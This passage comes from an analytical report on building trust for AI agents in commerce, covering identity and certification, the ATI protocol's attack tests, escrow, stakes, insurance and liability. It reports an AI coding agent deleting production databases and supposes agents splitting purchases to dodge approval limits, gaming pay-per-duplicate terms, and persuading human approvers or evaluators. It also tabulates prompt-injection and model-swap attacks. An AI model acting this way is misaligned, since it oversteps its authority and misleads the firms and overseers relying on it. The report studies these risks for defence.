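The payment systems are special cases of identity binding and certification, which Chan and colleagues propose for agents in general. Banks and many websites already authenticate their users, although a website account may reveal only a pseudonym. How to link that identity to an agent is less settled. A developer could attach an identity to an agent's output as metadata or a watermark, but others can strip metadata and may be able to remove a watermark. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and disclose it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

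The person behind an agent may not be the only one responsible for it. If an employee's agent causes harm, the company and a manager who reviewed the agent's actions may share responsibility. Identity binding can also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

Certification covers claims about the agent itself. Chan and colleagues' examples include how much autonomy it has and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A certificate could also cover how capable the agent is. A stronger agent may more easily manipulate a weaker one with a prompt injection, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

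Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should contain only claims that somebody can feasibly check, and warn that a certifier may not check even those. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by the company were significantly less trustworthy than others. One explanation is adverse selection, since a badge is most useful to sites with something to hide. The cleaning agent's operator would have the same incentive to buy a certificate from a careless auditor.

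An agent ID would hold the identifier, the certificates and any link to a responsible person. If the cleaning agent split its work among ten sub-agents, the ID could connect all of them to the agent the firm hired. It could also help an attacker identify a valuable target, such as an agent that often moves large sums.

### What existing systems already cover

Several established systems answer part of the four questions.

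| System | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Who controls a domain | Whom an agent represents and what it may do |
| Login delegation, such as OAuth | An account holder gave software limited access to a service | What the same software does elsewhere |
| Verifiable credential, a signed digital claim | A known issuer vouched for a fact, such as a company's registration | Whether the fact is still true and which model is running |
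| A bank's customer checks | Who owns an account | Whether a person or an agent is using it |

People disagree about how much agents need beyond existing systems. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, expects today's sign-in and access systems to remain the foundation. He sees the new problem as turning a person's instruction into clear limits that another organisation can check. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, emphasises gaps in payment systems, which are designed for a human who is present at the checkout and offer little support for permission given in advance.

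These positions are closer than they seem, because AP2 and similar protocols mostly recombine familiar signatures and credentials. The case for something new is stronger when organisations deal with each other, because a counterparty then also needs to know which model and instructions are behind a request.

### A test of checks between organisations

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes a way to establish who is behind an agent without a central authority. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange the public keys needed to verify those certificates. An organisation can vouch only for its own agents, so an attacker who broke into one issuer could not create agents that appeared to belong to another.

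In the released version of the software, an agent's identity token can list its approved model and tools and include a hash of its instructions. The agent then has to send a signed report of what it is running with each request, and the recipient compares the report with the token. Further rules check each action, such as an attempt to change another organisation's records. A log links each entry to the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

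The researchers tested the design on simulated universities with 14 kinds of attack. They ran most attacks 75 times, trying each of five wordings three times with each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks failed.

| Attack | Without ATI | With ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
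| Someone alters the agent's own instructions | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks added less than a millisecond per request.

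The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks, since including more cases of prompt injection would have lowered it. The results for each type of attack are more informative. Checks in ordinary code worked almost perfectly against false credentials and altered software, whichever model the agent used. They did not help when a genuine agent read a malicious document. Without ATI, two of the models never resisted the prompt injection, and another resisted it 93% of the time.

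The agents ran on older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer agents might resist more attacks by themselves. All the organisations ran inside one program on one computer. The attack tests did not use the released software, which depends on reports from the computer that runs the agent. The cleaning agent's operator can falsify these reports if it controls that computer. Hardware attestation would make this harder, but the prototype doesn't include it.

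ATI also only partly solves the problem of strangers. Two agents need no previous contact, but their organisations must have exchanged keys. If every pair among n organisations did so, they would need

n(n − 1) / 2

exchanges, which is 28 for the eight organisations in the simulation and 499,500 for 1,000. A shared directory needs only one registration from each. This is a practical reason why small firms may end up relying on a company such as Visa.

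### What companies have launched and what people use

"Know Your Agent" is a loose name for schemes that identify an agent, its operator and its permissions, by analogy with banks' "know your customer" checks. Visa and Cloudflare announced one of the main building blocks, the Trusted Agent Protocol, on 14 October 2025, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* gives merchants the specification and sample code. An approved agent can tell a merchant whether the customer already has an account there, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

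Much of the work on common standards is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents authenticate themselves, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The alliance's payments group, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, took AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points. In August, about two dozen companies joined another effort to standardise authorisation, as Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.

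EMVCo published its proposal on 1 September as a draft for comment and said only that it "may consider" Know Your Agent features in later publications. The draft puts no new requirements on subscription merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on a framework for recognising one another's trusted agents.

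So far, governments have mainly brought companies together and provided ways to prove identity. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies are working through a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reports that FIDO and a project called WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for agents. A wallet could let Ms Patel prove a fact about herself, but the furniture firm would still need a separate record of what she had allowed her agent to buy.

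There is much less evidence of use. The FIDO Alliance cites analysts' forecasts that agentic commerce could reach $5 trillion by 2030. Loosemore found that visits to US shops from generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a very small base. Most of these visitors were people doing research, and they were less likely to buy than other visitors. He also reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Neither of his figures measures purchases or claims by agents that carry a signed permission.

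### Agents that declare nothing

All of these schemes depend on agents identifying themselves. Loosemore points out that many may not, because an agent can work inside the customer's own browser or phone. The furniture firm then receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from Ms Patel, so a valid login shows that someone controls the account but doesn't show that a person is using it. Bot-detection software may sometimes flag the clicks as probably automated, but it can't establish whether she asked a program to make them.

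Loosemore proposes putting limits on important actions regardless of who appears to be taking them. The firm could cap the value of an order, ask for fresh confirmation before sending it to a new address, issue a receipt and provide a way to cancel. These measures also protect against people who steal passwords, so they are useful even if few agents ever place orders. But a confirmation helps only if the agent can't provide it. An agent that reads Ms Patel's email could click the link in the confirmation message, which is why AP2 keeps language models away from the screen where she gives permission.

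A website could instead encourage agents to declare themselves. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which might allow more requests per minute than the pages meant for people. They think setting up these channels could be urgent, because agents have a reason to use them while they struggle with human websites, and that reason weakens as agents improve.

### Private or public provision

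In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies will build most of the infrastructure agents need because it is good for business. People prefer agents they can control, and websites want to admit paying customers while keeping out spam. He sees a clear need for governments in only one task, giving others a way to verify official IDs. For most other problems, he recommends that governments monitor what companies build before intervening further.

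He thinks companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm that is spread widely. If many businesses used the same agent to manage their stock, one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack all their agents, but no single customer would pay much to prevent that. Similarly, US regulators did not standardise the "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading until after the 1987 crash. Companies may also set default spending limits too high or make an undo function hard to find. Regulation may be needed to prevent this, as it was to make fraudulent credit card charges easier to dispute.

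Chan's argument is most convincing for shopping, where card networks earn money from each purchase and already have rules for disputes. It is less clear who would profit from verifying a $200 data-cleaning agent. Loosemore similarly doesn't know whether the approach used for payments will work for benefits, health and housing. Governments could run a system themselves, but Chan notes that they may lack the technical skill and that people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance.

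### Open protocols and gatekeepers

Anyone can read the specification for Visa's protocol, but Visa decides which agents are in its directory. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a website exempt every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard from its other defences. The furniture firm might turn it on to avoid losing sales. An honest but unregistered agent from an independent developer would then face obstacles that a registered competitor would not.

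PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to whoever decides what AI agents may do. Kaushik thinks open standards can keep people from being locked into one company's system. They would at least let a developer register an agent with several directories without rebuilding it each time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, which would limit any one company's power but leave small merchants with more systems to support.

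Chan found no evidence yet that providers were favouring particular agents, but he recommends watching for it, especially where a provider also sells its own agents. A right to appeal rejection, or a rule guaranteeing merchants a choice of directories, would address favouritism more directly than publishing the technical format.

### Accountability and privacy

A record that helps settle disputes can also reveal a lot about a person. Verifiable Intent combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one record, according to the FIDO Alliance. Such a record may be harmless if it shows the purchase of a garden bench, but one that shows a medical test or a consultation with a lawyer could be damaging if it leaked. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and conclude that identity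 binding won't be appropriate for every use of agents.

Selective disclosure reduces the problem by showing each party only what it needs. The furniture firm would see that the bench fits Ms Patel's limits, and her payment provider would see the amount and payment method. A credential could also show that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming that person. However, the pattern of messages can reveal information even when their contents are hidden. ATI's log stores hashes instead of the details of each action, but its designers acknowledge that it may still expose which organisations deal with one another.

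An agent's operator can't be both fully anonymous and fully accountable, because a court can't order an unknown person to pay. A reasonable compromise is to ask for more identification as the possible harm grows. An agent that compares bench prices needs none. If an agent wants 20,000 customer records, the firm should know who operates it, or an intermediary should know and be committed to naming the operator if the records leak.

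### What greater capability changes

More capable agents should misread fewer permissions, and some will recognise a malicious document that would have fooled an older model. But people give them broader tasks, which are harder to turn into limits because more of the work will depend on judgement that a signed permission can't capture. Ordinary code can check whether a bench costs less than £200. If the instruction is to "make the garden nicer for under £5,000", the code can confirm the total but not whether the garden is nicer.

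Undeclared agents also become harder to detect as they become more capable. Chan observes that agents with good image processing can defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, and that tricks meant to confuse agents may stop working as agents become more robust. His earlier proposal to block any agent without an ID depends on these defences. Stronger agents therefore make it more useful to know who is responsible, but harder to force unwilling operators to identify themselves.

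A complete identity check would let the furniture firm attach a bad review to the company operating the cleaning agent, and let others refuse to deal with that company. It wouldn't show that the operator is honest, because a thief can register a company and sign every request. Whether bad reviews deter the thief depends on how the registrar checks new companies. If it checks only documents, and a capable agent can produce convincing ones for a new company each week, the thief can keep registering companies that have no bad reviews.

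## Limiting and repaying losses

The furniture firm can decide how much to risk even if it never learns whether the cleaning agent's operator is honest. If it pays only for work it has checked and sends a file that would be worthless to a thief, it has little reason to investigate the operator.

*Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* (2026), an unsigned discussion draft, generalizes this point. It argues that an agent's record and the threat of punishment are both unreliable because the agent's model can change and new identities are easy to create. It recommends that a counterparty instead ask how much it could lose and who would bear the loss. In the decision rule, this means reducing L, the size of the loss, or raising r, the share that safeguards prevent or repay, while accepting that q, the chance of failure, will stay uncertain.

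| Device | Who holds the money or power | What triggers it | Who judges | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The principal's bank, wallet or card network | A payment above the limit | Software | Bad purchases below the limit |
| Narrow access | The owner of the data or system | A request outside the permission | Software | Misuse of anything the agent can reach |
| Reversible actions | Whoever keeps the backup or can cancel | Someone notices a mistake in time | The system's owner | Leaked secrets, money already withdrawn |
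| Escrow | A third party or a program | Approval, rejection or a deadline | An evaluator | Harm beyond the payment |
| Stake | A platform or a program | A finding of misconduct | A platform, a jury or an automatic test | Undetected misconduct, losses above the stake |
| Insurance | An insurer | A claim | The insurer, then a court | Excluded events, losses above the policy limit |
| Legal liability | The operator, until a court orders payment | A lawsuit | A court | Operators that nobody can find or that have no money |

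### Limits on what an agent can reach

A spending cap works the same way whether an agent is confused, hijacked or dishonest, provided the agent cannot change the cap. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* distinguishes limits an agent can influence from those it can't. An agent can't easily talk its way past a bank's hard limit on a card. A rule that a person must approve large payments is weaker, because the agent may persuade that person to approve one or to link a second card.

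Several limits give more protection together when they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail in about one case in 8,000. But if one employee controls all three, an agent that deceives that employee defeats them all, and the chance of total failure could be close to 5%.

The firm can limit the loss from a stolen customer list by sending the cleaning agent less data. The agent may not need order histories to find duplicates. The firm could also replace each email address with a code, so that identical addresses still match but a thief can't email the customers. The agent would then miss duplicates in which one address has a typo.

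Another option is to split the 20,000 records equally among five operators. No single operator could then steal more than 4,000, although the average number of stolen records would stay the same if every operator was equally likely to steal. The split would also prevent operators from spotting duplicates whose two copies were in different portions.

Backups and cancellation periods help with reversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. A firebreak is a point in a chain of delegation where someone has to accept responsibility before the work continues. For example, someone should have to accept responsibility before an agent sends a customer list to a stranger.

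### Escrow under ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum and similar blockchains, published by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026). A program holds the money, and the database job would go like this:

1. The furniture firm describes the job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator.
2. The firm and the operator agree on $200, and the firm pays it into the program. The firm can no longer withdraw it at will.
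3. The operator submits a reference to the finished database, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the program pays the operator, or rejects it, and the program refunds the firm.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the firm.

This protects the operator if the client cancels halfway through, and the client if the operator takes the money and disappears. The evaluator can be a program, which suits work that a script can check, for example by looking for missing records.

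For other work, the parties have to trust the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject as it likes, and the standard provides no appeal. The firm may act as its own evaluator, but it could then keep the cleaned database and reject the work, or do nothing until the deadline and collect the refund. A third party may be biased toward approval, because the sample code published with the standard can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price on approval and pays nothing on rejection.

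*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator could corrupt the evaluator by bribing it, secretly running it, or filling the pool of evaluators with false identities. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion proposes that evaluators post stakes and that the system assign evaluators at random, so the client can't choose a friendly one. Somebody would still have to decide when an evaluator had judged wrongly.

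*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. Seven gave only limited assurance that approved work met the agreed requirements, and five gave none. The paper also points out that an honest provider under ERC-8183 has no way to get paid if the evaluator refuses to act. Unlike the software in CoopEval, no evaluator of real work sees every action.

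Several AI evaluators could vote on a $200 job, which would cost much less than hiring an expert. If each of three evaluators is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, a developer of evaluation software reported a small test in which three models judged 100 prompts. All three agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 difficult ones, and two of them were almost equally strict. The developer wrote the difficult prompts, so the disagreement rate may not apply to paid work.

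Even with a perfect evaluator, escrow would protect only the $200. The operator could deliver a flawless database, collect the fee and sell the customer list.

### The size of a stake

A stake can exceed the price of a job, so it can deter larger thefts. Gatta and colleagues add one to their model of reputation. As before, v is the business an agent handles in one period, θ is the share it could steal, f is its fee and K is the cost of restarting. Let s be the stake as a share of v, and a the cost of tying up each pound. In one period, a thief gets

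θv − sv − K

and an honest agent gets

fv − asv

Setting these equal and taking v at its maximum gives the stake at which theft stops being more profitable:

s = [θ − f − K/v] / (1 − a)

If θ is 0.5, f is 0.05, K/v is 0.05 and a is 0.02, the stake has to be about 41% of the volume. An agent that handles £1,000 would lock up £408 and end up with £42 whether it stole or acted honestly.

The one-period formula can require far too large a stake because it ignores the future fees that a thief gives up. In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 became a thief once it reached about 45% of its maximum volume. If a is 0.03, the one-period formula requires a stake of 61%. Gatta and colleagues' formula for slow-moving reputations counts future fees and implies that about 8% is enough. An agent that can rebuild its reputation quickly has less to lose, so it needs a stake closer to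 61%. The one-period formula also omits the cost of doing good work, which a thief avoids, and including that cost would raise the required stake.

Honest agents pay for the protection too. In the £1,000 example, locking up £408 costs about £8 per period, a sixth of the agent's £50 fee. Gatta and colleagues show that a higher stake also leads honest agents to put in less effort, because extra business becomes less profitable. They suggest paying interest on stakes, which would reduce both problems. A small developer might still be unable to raise the stake.

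The model bases the stake on the payments an agent handles, which is the wrong measure for the database job. A stake of 41% of $200 is $82, and a thief might sell the list for $5,000. The stake would have to reflect the value of what the agent can reach. A stake also does not deter a thief who can keep the theft secret, and it compensates the victim only if the rules give the victim the forfeited money.

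### Credit limits that false identities cannot raise

A dishonest operator can get around a cap on losses from each agent by creating more agents. AgentValve (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) limits the total loss from all the agents combined.

Suppose two honest businesses have each extended £10 of credit to a thief's agents, meaning that each is willing to put up to £10 of payments at risk. The thief creates 1,000 more agents and gives them huge credit limits with one another. Any payment from an honest buyer to one of these agents must still pass through one of the two £10 links, so honest buyers can have at most £20 at risk at any time.

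The software allows a payment only if a chain of links from buyer to seller has enough unused credit. It reserves that credit along the chain and sends the money straight to the seller. The buyer's rating then determines what happens:

- A good rating frees the reserved credit and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth as much as the payment.
- A neutral rating, or none before the deadline, frees the credit and changes nothing else.
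- A bad rating permanently removes the credit.

A new seller can get its first credit by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. That credit comes from a few designated accounts, which the design assumes are honest. A thief who wants to put £3,000 at risk, beyond any credit it received at the start, therefore has to pay £3,000 in fees or first make £3,000 of sales that honest buyers rate well.

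Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 agents that they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Even when they added as many as 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk never exceeded the original cap. Two simple rules based on total feedback allowed 10,000 times as much, but they were weak comparisons because they had no overall limit. The result for AgentValve mainly confirms that the software follows the mathematical proof.

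In tests of usefulness on a network built from real transactions, AgentValve approved at most 50% of payments. In 44% of cases, the network didn't have enough credit between buyer and seller for any method to succeed. With the tightest limits on the length and number of chains, AgentValve approved only 13%. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, it approved at least 99% once it could combine two or more chains of up to ten links. AgentValve could therefore be practical in a mature market, but in a young one it would turn away many honest sellers. Approving a payment over a direct link cost 4 to 21 cents.

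Malicious buyers can also use up credit between honest agents by giving honest sellers bad ratings. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains have at most ten links, attackers can destroy no more than £9 of this credit for each pound they pay to honest sellers. Limiting chain length therefore reduces the damage but also blocks some legitimate payments.

The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not the total over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, their credit becomes available again and the thief can repeat the fraud. Secret copying is worse, because a furniture firm whose customer list was copied during a database cleanup would be pleased with the clean database and give a good rating, which would raise the thief's limit. AgentValve also counts only payments, so its calculation would leave out the customer list, and it doesn't refund anyone.

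### Insurance

Insurance can cover losses far larger than the price of a job. If the cleaning agent's operator had $1 million of cover, the firm could worry less about an accidental leak. But liability policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so the operator's insurer would probably not pay if the operator sold the list. The firm would need its own theft insurance to cover that loss.

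Many insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. She has an interest in this view, because her company wants to supply the data that would let insurers price the risk.

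Insurance exclusions for any loss "arising out of" AI will probably cause disputes. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that businesses already use AI to draft marketing material and screen job applicants. An insurer might try to apply such an exclusion to an ordinary claim in which AI played a small part.

Policies without an exclusion may not cover the loss either. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how unclear cover can be. A cyber policy may require an attack, but nobody broke in. A professional liability policy normally covers customers' claims, not the company's own lost data. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers were still working out whether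 an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

New insurance products are filling part of the gap. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers claims against a business when its AI tool performs worse than expected. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). An insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to prevent them. It also has to track changes to each agent, because a new model or permission can alter the risk overnight.

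Agents that share a model are especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a £10,000 loss. If failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing £100,000, and the number of claims will exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all the agents run on one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update makes them all fail. The average cost is still £100,000 a year, but the bill in a year with a bad update is £10 million. An insurer that had saved £2 million, equal to 20 years of average claims, could pay only a fifth of that bill.

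### Legal liability

A court can order an operator to pay more than any escrow or stake holds, and existing law makes people responsible for much of what their software does. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute that the system caused the harm.

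The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Injured people normally still have to prove the defect and its link to their loss, though courts can presume these in some cases, so *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* overstates the change when it describes the directive as shifting the burden of proof onto whoever deploys an AI system. The directive leaves data leaks to privacy law. It compensates only individuals, so the furniture firm would have to rely on its contract with the operator to recover the cost of a ruined customer database.

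Payment law has a different gap. Under UK rules, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it. If a scammer tricks an agent that holds valid credentials into paying, the payment may count as authorised even though no person considered it.

A lawsuit over a $200 job would usually cost more than the fee, and the firm can sue only if it can identify the operator. The operator also needs enough money to pay damages. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that liability deters people too little when they could cause more harm than their assets would cover. An operator with £5,000 can lose no more from a £500,000 accident than from a £5,000 one. It can also put each agent in a separate company with an empty bank account.

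Compulsory insurance, which Catalini and colleagues favour, addresses this problem for accidents. The insurer pays the victim, and a careless operator faces higher premiums or can't operate. This works only if insurers will sell the cover, and the spread of exclusions suggests that many won't.

If a firm's customer list leaks, a court could order compensation for the firm's lost sales, and perhaps for its customers' costs of dealing with fraud, but anyone who has copied the list will still have it. Sending less data therefore protects better against this kind of harm than a promise of compensation.

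### How greater capability changes these protections

Better agents are given bigger jobs, and some protections are easier to scale up than others. Under the one-period formula, the operator of an agent handling £1 million would have to lock up £408,000, which many honest operators couldn't afford. An insurer can cover the same agent for a premium, provided the other agents it insures don't fail at the same time. Raising a spending cap costs nothing, but each increase reduces its protection.

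Capable agents are also better at finding gaps in an agreement. If the furniture firm pays for each duplicate removed, a skilled agent might notice that it can profit by merging fathers' records with their sons'. It might also split one large purchase into ten that each fall below the approval limit. Sun and colleagues warn that a provider's wording can change an honest AI evaluator's verdict even when the facts stay the same, so a more persuasive agent could get escrow payments released for poor work more often.

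More capable AI also makes protection cheaper. An AI monitor can read every log entry, and an AI evaluator can examine a $200 dispute that no lawyer would take. AI can now write formal proofs for real software, and these could show that a program enforcing a spending cap has no flaw of a specified kind. These improvements help most where a computer can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues think that for tasks with serious consequences, careful monitoring may make using an AI agent more expensive than hiring a person.

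### Limits that widen with evidence

The main objection to tight limits is that they waste a good agent's abilities. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* concedes that an agent with a daily spending limit of $1 is very safe but useless. A firm that lets a highly capable agent handle only £100 at a time may lose more from missed opportunities than it would have lost from the agent's failures.

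The usual reply is to start with low limits and raise them as evidence accumulates, as in the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The firm can use the 3/n rule to estimate how fast to raise them. If it will accept an expected loss of £5 per job, it can put up to 5n/3 pounds at risk after n jobs without a failure.

| Jobs without a failure | Highest sum at risk |
|---|---|
| 30 | £50 |
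| 300 | £500 |
| 3,000 | £5,000 |
| 300,000 | £500,000 |

A patient thief could follow this schedule and then take the £5,000, so the firm needs a second limit based on what the operator would lose by stealing. If the operator has a £400 stake, would pay £50 to restart and would give up £550 in future fees, it has £1,000 to lose. If victims detect half of all thefts, the expected penalty is £500. The firm should use the lower of the two limits, so after 300 clean jobs, further clean jobs don't justify a higher sum. To justify one, the operator would have to post a larger stake or theft detection would have to improve.

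If the model changes, the number of clean jobs should reset to zero, but the stake and the operator's future fees still count. If the operator can copy a customer list without anyone noticing, the second limit is close to zero however long the record is. The firm would then have to remove the valuable data from the file or have the agent work in a sealed environment that the operator cannot see into.
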